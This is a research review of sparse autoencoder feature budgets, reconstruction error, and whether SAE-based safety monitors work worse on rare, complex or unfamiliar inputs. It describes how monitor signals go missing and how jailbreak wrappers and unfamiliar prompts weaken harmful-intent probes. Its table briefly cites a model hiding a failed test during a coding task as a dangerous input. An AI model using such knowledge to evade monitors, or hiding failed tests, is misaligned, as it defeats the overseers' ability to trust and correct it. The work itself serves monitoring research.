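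The counts of 200 neurons for a point of grammar and 257 for a two-step question come from different procedures, so they don't show that the two-step question takes only slightly more neurons. The 200 are the number needed to reproduce a behavior across many sentences, while the 257 are those whose attribution exceeded 0.5% of the total on a single question, the one about Dallas. A lower cut-off would have produced a larger circuit for that question.

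### Two tasks don't make a difficulty scale

Elimadi's comparison has a similar problem if one reads it as comparing an easy task with a hard one, because nothing shows that name tracking is harder. GPT-2 Small gets it right more than 99% of the time, so it is easy by the model's success rate.

The counts also differ for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Elimadi measured name tracking at the three places where a name appears and at the final token, but number comparison only at the starting year and the final token. The totals also cover 1,000 prompts. At an average of 32 active features per token, four tokens in one prompt would have about 128, so most of the 1,600 must come from differences between prompts. A set of prompts with many different names will activate many different features, even if each prompt is equally simple. Counting features separately for each prompt would remove this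 effect.

A fair test would vary difficulty within one task and keep the wording, the measured positions and the faithfulness threshold the same. No published study appears to have done this for circuit size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines whether circuits stay the same across examples of a task and differ between tasks, but none of its six tasks has several steps. Arora and colleagues used agreement sentences that would suit this test, ranging from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". However, their main results average over all four sentence types, so they don't show whether the longer constructions need more neurons.

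The family stories would suit such a test because they have one-token answers and a known number of steps. A researcher could add irrelevant sentences to the short stories to equalize length, trace a circuit for each story, and plot circuit size against the number of steps. Faithfulness would still be hard to measure on the hardest stories, because it is a ratio whose denominator is the difference between the model's preference on the normal prompt and on the altered one. When the model's preference barely differs between the two prompts, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes unstable. Restricting the test to stories that the model solves would avoid this but would also remove many of the hardest ones, where a larger circuit would be of most interest.

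## What goes wrong when an explanation is allowed too few features?

Researchers have not settled how much the number of features varies with difficulty. The effects of too small a feature budget are clearer, because researchers can test SAEs on artificial data whose true features they chose. Too small a budget can leave features out of an input's explanation. During training, it can also distort the SAE's dictionary of features, which makes the explanation of every input worse, including the easy ones.

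### Small errors and missing features

Suppose that an activation has 64 active features at right angles to one another, and that an SAE with a perfect dictionary keeps the 32 with the largest coefficients. If the coefficients are practically equal, the SAE loses half of the squared length. If they instead fall off as 1/i, so that the largest is 1, the second 1/2 and the last 1/64, the share it loses is

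(1/33² + … + 1/64²) / (1/1² + … + 1/64²) = 0.0153 / 1.629 ≈ 0.9%

An SAE that reproduces 99% of an activation looks excellent, but the feature ranked 40th is missing in both cases:

| | Equal coefficients | Coefficients of 1/i |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with k = 32 | 50% | 0.94% |
| Loss with k = 40 | 37.5% | 0.56% |
| Share of the 40th feature alone | 1.6% | 0.04% |

With coefficients of 1/i, raising k from 32 to 40 lowers the loss by less than half a percentage point, but a monitor that looks for the 40th feature receives no signal at 32 and the whole signal at 40. The size of the error therefore doesn't show whether the important features survived. A weak but important feature can be missing when the error is small, and when the error is large, as with the equal-coefficient activation, the lost half might be irrelevant to the monitor.

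Allowing more features lets weak ones in but doesn't make them reliable. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* compared TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 with k, the number of features allowed, set to 32, 64 and 128. It measured how often rare features, those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, stayed active after a paraphrase. The rate fell from 64.5% at k = 32 to 49.7% at k = 128, even though reconstruction improved. With a larger k, the coefficients near the cut-off are closer together, so features there are easier to displace. One rare feature ranked 128th on the original sentence, just making the cut-off at k = 128, but fell to 155th on the paraphrase and missed it.

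This doesn't mean the smaller budget preserved more, because the measure covers only features active on the original text. A feature that the SAE leaves out of both versions doesn't count against it.

### What a small budget does to the dictionary

The example above assumed a perfect dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show in *Sparse but Wrong* (ICML 2026) that an SAE trained with too small a budget doesn't learn one.

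Their smallest experiment uses five artificial features at right angles, each active on 40% of inputs, so two are active on average. They call this average the true L0. Feature 0 tends to appear together with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. The researchers used a BatchTopK SAE, whose budget is an average and so doesn't have to be a whole number. With a budget of 2, it learned all five features exactly.

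The researchers then lowered the budget to 1.8 and started training from the correct features, so that any change would come from training rather than an unlucky start. Features 1 to 4 each picked up a component of feature 0. When they made feature 0 less likely to appear with the others, the four features picked up a negative component of it instead. When the features were uncorrelated, they didn't mix. At budgets below 1.7, the learned features barely resembled the true ones.

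This mixing is a form of feature hedging, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named and first described in SAEs whose dictionaries were too small. Negative components could be especially common in language, because most concepts rarely appear together. *Sparse but Wrong* gives the example of a "French poetry" feature with a negative component of "Harry Potter". A monitor that relied on this feature would get a lower reading from a French poem about Harry Potter.

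A larger experiment used 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. With a budget of 11, the SAE again learned every feature exactly. With a budget of 5, every learned feature contained parts of others, and the most common features were the worst affected. A budget of 18 also caused mixing, but the SAE still learned many features correctly.

When the researchers started with a budget of 2 and raised it to 11 during training, the SAE still learned many wrong features, but when they started at 20 and lowered it to 11, it learned the right ones. Anyone who finds that an SAE's budget was too small may therefore have to train a new SAE from scratch.

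### Why training rewards the wrong features

Limited to 5 features per input, the SAE reconstructed the 50-feature data with a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct features under the same limit. Because training minimizes this error, it favors the SAE's wrong dictionary over the correct features.

Suppose that an SAE can use only one feature per token, and that "country" appears alone on 40% of tokens and together with "North America" on another 40%, always at strength 1. The correct dictionary, which has one feature for each concept, loses one concept whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.4. Using these same probabilities, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that tilting the "country" feature partway toward "North America" cuts the error to about 0.15. A dictionary with one feature for "country" and another for "North American country" would have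 no error, but that would be absorption, and "North America" would have no feature of its own.

The paper also proves, more generally, that the correct dictionary never has the lowest average error if the SAE sometimes keeps one feature and drops another that is also present. For example, suppose that features i and j are both present at strength 1, and the SAE keeps i but drops j. If the direction for i is tilted toward j, so that it includes a tenth as much of j as of i, the error on this input falls from 1 to 0.80. On an input that contains i alone, the same tilt adds an error of only 0.01. The tilt therefore reduces the average error if the SAE drops j on more than about one in twenty of the inputs that contain i. If the SAE drops j less often than that, a smaller tilt still reduces the average error.

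This proof implies that even uncorrelated features should mix, but in the experiments only correlated features did. This is probably because the proof leaves out the SAE's learned offsets. In *Feature Hedging*, an SAE with a single feature, trained on two uncorrelated concepts, learned the first concept exactly and put the average amount of the second into its offset. Once the offset supplies that average, adding some of j to feature i helps only if j is more common or less common than usual when i is active.

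These results undermine a standard way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against average L0 and prefer the design with the lower error. In the toy experiments, the correct dictionary has a higher error than a wrong one whenever L0 is below its true value. The comparison of TopK, BatchTopK and SoftSAE by explained variance has the same weakness, because the design that reconstructs activations best at a given L0 may be using the wrong features.

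Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct features in larger artificial datasets either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a dataset with 16,384 features, many arranged in hierarchies. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction of the designs tested but recovered the true features poorly. The design that recovered them best had poor reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, report that three of the four designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The average number of features allowed per input was correct in these tests, so a wrong L0 isn't the only cause of poor recovery.

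### Looking for the right L0

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers need an indirect sign that the budget is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how similar the features in a dictionary are to one another. When several features have picked up parts of the same concept, their directions move closer together. The test averages the absolute cosine over all pairs:

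c = 2 / (h(h − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

Here h is the number of features in the dictionary and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. In the 50-feature experiment, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11. When the researchers trained SAEs with room for only 25 of the 50 features, c was lowest at about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were active on average. The right L0 therefore depends on the size of the dictionary, and it isn't a count of all the concepts in an activation.

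The researchers trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B at many values of L0. The similarity between features rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance peaked near the same L0 on more than 100 probing tasks, in which a simple classifier must detect a property of a text from a few SAE features. They estimated that the correct L0 was 200 to 250 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and around 200 for a layer of Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0.

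There is good evidence against a very low L0, but much weaker evidence for choosing 200 over, say, 150. At layer 5 of Gemma, similarity was almost flat over a wide range of L0, so the researchers looked for the point where it starts to climb instead of the lowest point. They say the test is better at ruling out clearly wrong values than at finding the best one. The probing results are useful support. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that this kind of probing was the most reliable of the benchmarks tested, although it struggled to separate variants of the same design. The claim about most SAEs also rests on a few layers of two small models, and the right L0 may be different in larger models.

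*Feature Hedging* found that very low L0 increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but Chanin and colleagues call the effect minor compared with that of dictionary size. They measured hedging by how far the existing features of Gemma SAEs shifted toward 64 new ones added to the dictionary. An old feature should shift if it had been standing in for a concept that now has its own feature. This test detects mixing with concepts that had no feature of their own, so it could miss mixing between two features that were both already in the dictionary, which the low-L0 experiments found.

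### Budgets that are too large

A budget that is too large can also make an explanation worse. If a token has two features and the budget is 32, 30 slots are left over. Because features overlap slightly in real models, many irrelevant ones can have small positive coefficients, and TopK fills the leftover slots with the largest of these. Stępień and colleagues argue that this is how a fixed budget adds noise to the explanations of simple inputs, but they don't measure how much.

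The problem may be smaller than the number of spare slots suggests. Many TopK SAEs set any negative coefficients to zero after ranking them, which leaves those slots empty. An SAE can therefore use fewer than k features on an input if its encoder has learned to give irrelevant features negative coefficients. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* reports that the lowest of the k selected coefficients is often negative when k is large.

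A large budget also affects what the SAE learns. When the budget allows more features than needed, many different dictionaries can reconstruct the data perfectly, and nothing in training favors the true one. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a post about a toy model with 20 features and a true L0 of 5, found that too large a budget mostly damaged rare features, while too small a budget damaged common ones first. Training with a small and a large budget at the same time recovered all the true features. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports other experiments with known features, in which TopK recovered 100% of them at k = 32, 93.9% at 64 and 86.7% at 128.

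*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) provides some evidence from real activations. It tested whether a feature's description was good enough to predict where the feature would be active, and the share of features that passed fell as k rose from 10 to 160. That is hard to reconcile with a correct L0 of 200 to 250, unless the best value depends on what the SAE is for. Results on artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* suggest that it does. At a higher L0, features missed fewer occurrences of their concepts but were also active more often when the concepts were absent. Someone building a monitor who worries more about missed signals than false alarms might therefore choose a higher L0 than someone who wants features that are easy to describe.

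### Is a budget that is right on average good enough?

The correct L0 in *Sparse but Wrong* is an average over inputs. The number of active features varied between inputs in its toy experiments, but BatchTopK could use more latents on inputs with more active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to apply to TopK as well, though they didn't train any TopK SAEs. They also didn't examine whether an L0 that is correct on average still distorts the features that occur mainly on complex inputs.

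It could. Suppose that 90% of inputs have 20 active features and the other 10% have 110, for an average of 29. A TopK SAE with k = 29 has room to spare on the simple inputs and drops 81 features on each complex one. A feature that is equally common on both kinds of input will mostly appear where there is enough room. A feature that appears only on complex inputs will always appear where the budget is about a quarter of what the input needs. (BatchTopK, AdaptiveK and SoftSAE are meant to avoid this.)

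Features of this kind would also be correlated, which is the condition that led to mixing in the toy experiments. If two features each appear on half of the complex inputs and on none of the simple ones, they will appear together on about 2.5% of all inputs, ten times as often as two unrelated features that are equally common. The general proof in *Sparse but Wrong* also suggests that mixing would occur here, because it requires only that some inputs have more than k active features, even if the average is no higher than k.

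In Gemma, some features seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the L0 was too low for some features and too high for others at the same time. They compared features rather than simple and complex inputs, but if they are right, no single average L0 can suit the whole dictionary.

An SAE can learn a good dictionary even when it is allowed too few features on many inputs. The best evidence comes from Korznikov and colleagues, who trained a TopK SAE with k = 20 on artificial data with 3,200 features, of which an average of 20 were active. Each feature was active independently of the others, so about 44% of inputs must have had more than 20. TopK still recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. BatchTopK, which can use more features on some inputs than on others, recovered almost none of them.

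But this was a mild test. Most inputs had between 15 and 25 active features, so the shortages were small, and the features were independent, so mixing them had little benefit for the SAE. The distortion could also be slight in real models, because TopK drops the features with the smallest coefficients, and mixing in a dropped feature helps less when its coefficient is small.

No published study appears to have tested the idea directly. A test would have to separate complexity from rarity, because features that occur only on complex inputs are probably also rare. When Korznikov and colleagues made some features much rarer than others, TopK recovered only 43% of the features and mostly missed the rare ones, even though rare features were no more likely than common ones to appear on crowded inputs. A fair experiment would give TopK the right average budget and check whether it recovers features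 confined to complex inputs less well than equally common features spread over all inputs.

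## Which inputs are explained worst?

Experiments on artificial data show that an SAE limited to too few features misses some of those in the data, but they don't show which inputs to a real model are affected most. If SAEs explain hard inputs worst, a monitor that relies on SAE features will be least reliable on those inputs. But the worst-explained inputs could also just be long, contain rare words, or differ from the SAE's training text. Researchers know a good deal about how SAE error varies across tokens, but they have hardly tested whether it varies with task difficulty.

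### Large and small dictionaries fail on the same tokens

Engels and colleagues studied SAE errors on ordinary text. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and reconstructed the activations with public SAEs, including those from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because early tokens are easier to reconstruct, so the results don't cover short inputs such as a one-line question. They trained a linear probe on 150,000 of the remaining 247,000 or so activations to predict the squared size of the reconstruction error, and tested it on the rest. For most SAEs the probe explained 70% to 95% of the variance in error size, though it did worse in the first and last few layers.

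Missing features would produce this kind of predictability. Suppose a dictionary lacks two features at right angles, with strengths 2 and 1 whenever they are present. The squared error is 5 when both are present, 4 when only the first is, 1 when only the second is, and 0 otherwise. A probe that gives the first direction a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1 predicts all four values exactly. If longer activations have larger errors, a probe could also do well by measuring the activation's length, but Engels and colleagues found that length alone was a significantly worse predictor.

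They also compared SAEs of different sizes, all with an average L0 of about 60. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's errors well, though less well when the two sizes were far apart. A larger SAE therefore has lower error, but the tokens it explains worst are mostly the same.

### Would more features help?

The answer depends on whether "more" means a larger dictionary or a larger budget for each token. Engels and colleagues separated two kinds of error by fitting a matrix B that predicts the whole error vector from the activation, rather than only its size:

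x − x̂ = Bx + n

Bx is the linear error, and the remainder, n, is the nonlinear error. The linear error accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the total error, depending on the SAE.

A feature that the dictionary lacks tends to produce linear error. If an SAE has no feature for "starts with C", the error always contains that part of the activation, so doubling the strength of the concept doubles the error. A feature that is in the dictionary but that the SAE sometimes drops can produce nonlinear error. In the "Canada" example, a TopK autoencoder with k = 2 dropped "starts with C" at strength 1. At strength 4, it would keep that feature and drop "North America". The error along the "starts with C" direction is therefore 0 when the concept is absent, 1 at strength 1 and 0 again at strength 4, which no linear function can reproduce. Engels and colleagues suspect that nonlinear error consists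 mostly of mistakes the SAE introduces, and dropping a feature it has learned would be one of them.

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, larger dictionaries had less linear error. The nonlinear error stayed at about the same share of the total variance when average L0 was fixed, but fell when average L0 was higher. So a larger dictionary recovers missing features, but reducing the remaining error seems to take a larger budget, which supports the idea that budgets cause part of the error. These results are averages over tokens, so they don't show whether a larger budget helped the worst-explained tokens most, as one would expect if those tokens had the most concepts.

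Choosing the features more carefully made little difference. Engels and colleagues kept the same dictionary and number of active features per token, but replaced the encoder with a slower search for good coefficients for each activation. The total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) fell by only 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear error hardly changed.

Some of the error may not consist of features. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and the features they found in the nonlinear error were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are too small to show that the two kinds of error are fundamentally different. Both affect the model, since adding either one back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of the error added.

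### Are the badly explained tokens the hard ones?

The closest thing to a direct test is a side experiment by Engels and colleagues on Gemma 2 9B. They tried to predict the size of the error from one simple property at a time: the token's identity, the length of the activation, the number of active features, or the model's loss (the surprisal of the next token). Each predicted the error significantly worse than the full activation did, except in the first few layers, where token identity did best.

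Surprisal is therefore not the main thing that determines the error. But the comparison is uneven, because surprisal is one number and an activation in this model has 3,584 numbers. Testing each property alone also can't show whether surprisal matters among tokens that are otherwise alike. Variance explained has no sign, so it doesn't show whether tokens with high surprisal have larger or smaller errors.

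It is also unclear whether to use the surprisal of the current token or the next one. Suppose a text about Central Asia mentions "Kazakhstan", which a model might process as "Kazakh" followed by "stan". "Kazakh" may be surprising, but "stan" is almost certain to follow it. At "Kazakh", the next token's surprisal is therefore close to zero, even though the activation there has to represent new information.

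Lieberum and colleagues compared kinds of text instead. In *Gemma Scope*, they replaced activations with SAE reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text from different parts of the Pile, a large collection of documents. Predictions worsened least on a set of mathematics questions and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. The researchers suggest that this is because the mathematics set is formulaic and the SAEs were trained mostly on English text. If so, familiarity matters more here than difficulty, since a calculation can be hard even when it is written with only digits and a few stock phrases. But the model may also have been unable to work out the answers with its original activations, in which case a poor reconstruction would not make its predictions much worse.

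No published study appears to compare reconstruction error across graded levels of difficulty, such as the five levels of MATH-500. But researchers have found several other factors that raise the error, and each could make hard inputs look badly explained.

### Abnormally large activations

A few tokens have activations ten to a hundred times longer than any others. Their main role is to receive the model's attention when no earlier token is relevant. The first token of a text is usually one of them. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B sometimes has a second, often a digit. In layers 6 to 15 of that model, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the SAEs' reconstruction error, though nothing suggests that these tokens are hard.

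The same paper handled this problem by excluding every token whose activation had a squared length more than 20 times the median. These were less than 1% of tokens in all five models tested. Excluding them changed the share of each activation's squared length that the SAEs reproduced by less than 0.03 in four of the models, so the problem is severe in some models and minor in others.

Delisle and Tan corrected for it during training with a method they call bypass. They removed the single direction that these activations dominate, trained the SAE on what was left, and then added the direction back to the reconstruction. The table shows the average squared error in all the other directions. These errors are comparable only within a model.

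| Model | Tokens | Share of tokens | Standard SAE | With bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Abnormally large | 1.4% | 247 | 106 |
| | Ordinary | 98.6% | 576 | 565 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Abnormally large | 2.9% | 159 | 61 |
| | Ordinary | 97.1% | 385 | 382 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Abnormally large | 1.9% | 21,004 | 2,506 |
| | Ordinary | 98.1% | 1,167 | 989 |

In Qwen, the standard SAE's error on a large activation is 18 times its error on an ordinary one, and the fewer than 2% of tokens with large activations account for about a quarter of the total error. A ranking by absolute error would put these tokens among the worst explained in the text. A ranking by relative error would probably put them among the best, because the error is less than 0.3% of a large activation's squared length. In GPT-2 and Pythia, large activations have smaller errors than ordinary ones.

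Bypass also helped on ordinary tokens, especially in Qwen. In that model, an average of 27 of the 64 features active on an ordinary token pointed partly along the dominant direction, which left fewer for everything else. When Delisle and Tan replaced Qwen's activations with the standard SAE's reconstructions, the model's average surprisal rose by 0.115 nats, equivalent to an 11% drop in the probability of each correct token. With bypass, it rose by 0.065 nats, 43.8% less. In the other eight models, bypass reduced the rise by between 0.6% and 10.6%, so this confound can't explain most of the error in general.

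The dominant direction probably explains little of what Engels and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, because they excluded the first 200 positions. Delisle and Tan report that excluding the first position in that model cuts the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%.

### Position in the text

In *Gemma Scope*, reconstruction error started close to zero, rose quickly over the first few tokens and then rose more slowly. Gao and colleagues also found that later tokens in GPT-2 were harder to reconstruct, and suggest that activations at later positions contain more features. If they are right, a fixed budget of features should produce more error as the context gets longer, just as it should when tasks get harder.

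However, an SAE may leave out a concept at one token after including it a few tokens earlier. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the features active on earlier tokens can account for part of the error on a later one, though they account for less of it as the distance grows. If a monitor reads the whole text, such an omission is less serious than missing the concept entirely.

Hard problems tend to have long solutions, so an effect of position can again look like an effect of difficulty. Suppose the FVU is 0.15 over the first 200 tokens of any solution and 0.20 after that. A 200-token solution to an easy problem would average 0.15, and an 800-token solution to a hard one would average 0.19.

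The link between length and difficulty is strong enough for this to matter. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) used two sets of competition mathematics problems and measured difficulty by how other models performed on them. Among problems a model solved, difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the length of the solution, but only 0.14 with the average entropy of its tokens. A study of reconstruction error would therefore have to measure difficulty and entropy separately.

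### Rare tokens and unfamiliar text

An SAE trains on far more examples of common words than of rare ones. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) gave GPT-2 single tokens with no other context and reconstructed the activations with a public SAE. More common tokens had smaller reconstruction errors and activated fewer features. They estimate that between 35% and 45% of this SAE's features mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

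A rare token without any context gives the model no problem to solve, so its larger error reflects a lack of training examples. Rarity affects the feature counts too. If a technical proof activates more features than a children's story, that may be because the proof uses rarer words.

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy was to store one vector for each token in the vocabulary and add it to the reconstruction:

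x̂ = W_dec z + b + L(t)

Here L(t) is the stored vector for token t. It starts training as the activation the model produces for that token on its own, so the features only have to describe what the context adds. On GPT-2, these SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. On layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, substituting the reconstructions raised the model's loss by 4.5%, compared with 7.6% for an ordinary TopK autoencoder with the same k, though both were undertrained. The stored vectors contain nothing about context, so the features they made unnecessary had mostly been describing which token was present, rather than anything the model had computed about it.

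Familiar words can also appear in unfamiliar combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a toy example with three concepts. The training data pair the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. SAEs failed to reconstruct the new pair even when the researchers gave them the correct concepts during training. Sparse coding, which searches for the best coefficients separately for each input, succeeded. Engels and colleagues tried this kind of search on ordinary text, and it barely helped, but ordinary text may contain few really new combinations.

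Difficulty itself could raise the error, because hard problems often require combining familiar ideas in a new way. An encoder that wasn't trained on the combination could encode it incorrectly even if the number of concepts were no higher than usual, and a larger concept budget wouldn't necessarily fix that.

In image models, unfamiliar inputs raise FVU enough that *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses a high FVU as a warning that an SAE doesn't suit the images it is receiving. If a high FVU is a sign of unfamiliar inputs, it is poor evidence of difficult ones unless the researcher has ruled out unfamiliarity.

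### What the errors cost the model

A large reconstruction error matters less if the model doesn't use the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. Researchers test this by replacing the real activations with the reconstructions and checking whether the model can still do its task.

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, did this with LLaVA-Next, a model that answers questions about images. They trained SAEs on activations from images and their captions, with an average of five active features per token. On held-out captions, replacing activations with the SAEs' reconstructions harmed the model's predictions about as little as it does with text-only SAEs. On three question-answering benchmarks, accuracy fell slightly when they replaced only the image tokens' activations. When they replaced the activations for all tokens, accuracy dropped nearly to chance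 and the model stopped giving coherent answers.

They attribute the collapse to unfamiliar inputs, since the SAEs were trained on captions and simple instructions while the benchmarks use complex multiple-choice questions. Another possible cause is the small budget of five features per token, which may be enough to continue a caption but not to follow a question and weigh the options. Training one SAE on the same data with a much larger budget, and another on multiple-choice questions with the same small budget, would show which explanation is right.

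The good result for image tokens is also weaker than it looks. In a separate experiment, Rajaram and colleagues found that completely erasing the image tokens after layer 12 had a negligible effect on the coherence of the model's descriptions. By then the model has moved the relevant image information into the text tokens. Three of their five SAEs read later layers, where even a very bad reconstruction of the image tokens might have done little harm.

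Substitution at a single token can be harmless for a similar reason. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) substituted the SAE's reconstruction only at the last token before the answer, at one layer, and found no change in accuracy or in the entropy of the answers. Later layers still have access to the intact activations of earlier tokens, so they may be able to restore what the SAE left out. They can't do this when the activations of all tokens are replaced.

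The size of an error is therefore an unreliable guide to its effect. Gao and colleagues found that the first token of a text has a lower relative error than other tokens, yet substituting its reconstruction harms the model's predictions more. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested six SAEs on one layer of a small Gemma 3 model. It measured the correlation between a prompt's FVU and mistakes in predicting which way the model's behavior would shift when several features changed together. The correlations were −0.08, −0.11 and −0.01 across three simple tasks, so better reconstruction didn't mean fewer mistakes.

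### A regression that would separate the causes

A researcher could test the claim about difficulty by collecting solutions to a graded set of problems, recording every token's activation and reconstruction error, and fitting

ln eᵢ = β₁D + β₂Sᵢ + β₃Hᵢ + β₄ ln‖xᵢ‖ + p(i) + v(tᵢ) + noise

where eᵢ is the squared error at token i divided by the activation's squared distance from the mean. D is the problem's difficulty level, Sᵢ is the surprisal of the token just read, and Hᵢ is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next one. The term p(i) is a separate constant for each range of positions, and v(tᵢ) is a constant for each token in the vocabulary. Together they restrict the comparison to occurrences of the same token at similar positions, such as an equals sign about 300 tokens into an easy solution and a hard one. If β₁ is 0.05, each level of difficulty raises the relative error by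 about 5%.

Difficulty varies only between problems, so MATH-500 provides 500 independent observations of it, however many tokens the solutions contain. Treating every token as independent could make a chance difference look statistically significant. The researcher should also run the regression with and without activation length as a control. If tokens from harder problems have longer activations because they involve more concepts, holding length constant would remove part of the effect the test is meant to find.

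The equation has no term for distance from the SAE's training data, which nobody knows how to measure well. Instead, the researcher could train one SAE on general web text and another on a large collection of mathematical solutions, with every difficulty level equally represented, and fit the regression for both. If β₁ is clearly positive for the first and close to zero for the second, hard problems were merely unfamiliar to the first SAE. If β₁ stays positive for both, the researcher could train more SAEs on the same solutions with larger budgets. If a shortage of features were the cause, β₁ would shrink as the budget grows.

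The size of an error is a poor guide to its effect, so the same regression should also use a second outcome, namely how much the model's prediction changes when the researcher substitutes the reconstruction at that token alone.

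## Are safety-critical inputs explained worse than others?

Rare concepts and unfamiliar text raise an SAE's error, and perhaps difficulty does too. This matters for safety if dangerous inputs tend to have these properties. The worry amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. Safety-critical inputs tend to be complex or rare.
2. SAEs explain complex or rare inputs worse than others.
3. What an SAE leaves out of these inputs includes what a monitor needs.
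4. So monitors that read SAE features work worst on safety-critical inputs.

Step 3 needs its own evidence, because the size of an SAE's error doesn't show whether it kept the features a monitor needs.

### Hard, rare, unfamiliar and dangerous

The argument is persuasive partly because it runs several properties together. A concept is rare if the SAE's training text seldom contains it. An input is unfamiliar if its form is unlike that text, even if each of its concepts is common. Neither property makes an input hard, and none of the three makes it dangerous:

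| Input | Hard | Rare in web text | Unfamiliar form | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line request for help building a bomb | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same request inside an elaborate role-play | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competition problem in number theory | Yes | Somewhat | No | No |
| Recipe in a seldom-written dialect | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model hiding a failed test during a long coding task | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |

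Many harmful requests are short and plain, so they are better described as rare than as complex. Deception during a long task may well be complex, but researchers have mostly tested monitors on short prompts.

Danger can also stay constant while the features change. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, presented the same requests with irrelevant sentences, format wrappers or small edits. In all 27 SAEs they tested, a new context or wrapper changed the active features more than edits to words or punctuation did. They also trained linear classifiers on SAE features to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and looked for prompts that a classifier got right in their original form but wrong in at least two of ten variants. A prompt's original distance from the decision threshold predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.86 on Gemma 3 4B and 0.90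 on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the effect of the features that repeatedly changed raised this to 0.94 and 0.96. An unfamiliar wrapper can therefore upset a safety classifier without making the request any harder or more dangerous. (Raw activations change with the wrapper too, so this isn't a fault of SAEs alone.)

### What a dictionary loses about harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested step 3 more directly. They trained classifiers on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B to separate harmful requests in HarmBench, a collection of dangerous prompts, from ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset. Some harmful prompts came with jailbreaks, additions meant to make a model comply. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The training set had 4,046 examples. A further 3,850 examples came from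 other datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training set.

A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on new prompts of familiar kinds and 0.999 on prompts of unfamiliar kinds. So the activations contain a clear signal of harmful intent that a very simple classifier can detect.

A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected them to do better, because a probe with only a few meaningful inputs has fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns.

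In a comment exchange with the team, interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that this isn't a fair test of an SAE. Even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, he argued, a few of its features might generalize no better than a linear probe, because "harmful intent" could depend on many concepts. A team member replied that a large gap still counts against SAEs, either because they failed to learn the concept or because the concepts they did learn aren't the ones a monitor needs.

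Another of the team's experiments avoids this objection because it doesn't limit how many features the probe can use. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, x̂, instead of the raw activation, x. This probe scored only 0.002 lower than the raw-activation probe on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. If these are differences in AUROC, then on unfamiliar prompts the raw-activation probe misranks one in a thousand pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, while the reconstruction probe misranks about one in twenty.

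Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards relevant information. That is plausible, but the probe may have learned a direction that works only for reconstructions of familiar prompts. Training another probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would show whether the information is still there. In either case, the probe's performance drops mainly on unfamiliar prompts. Familiar kinds of harmful request are just as dangerous, yet the SAE preserved nearly everything the probe needed to recognize them.

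### Harmless concepts have the same problem

Showing that SAEs explain dangerous inputs worse than others requires testing both. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks. Most were unrelated to safety, such as identifying whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether an athlete plays basketball.

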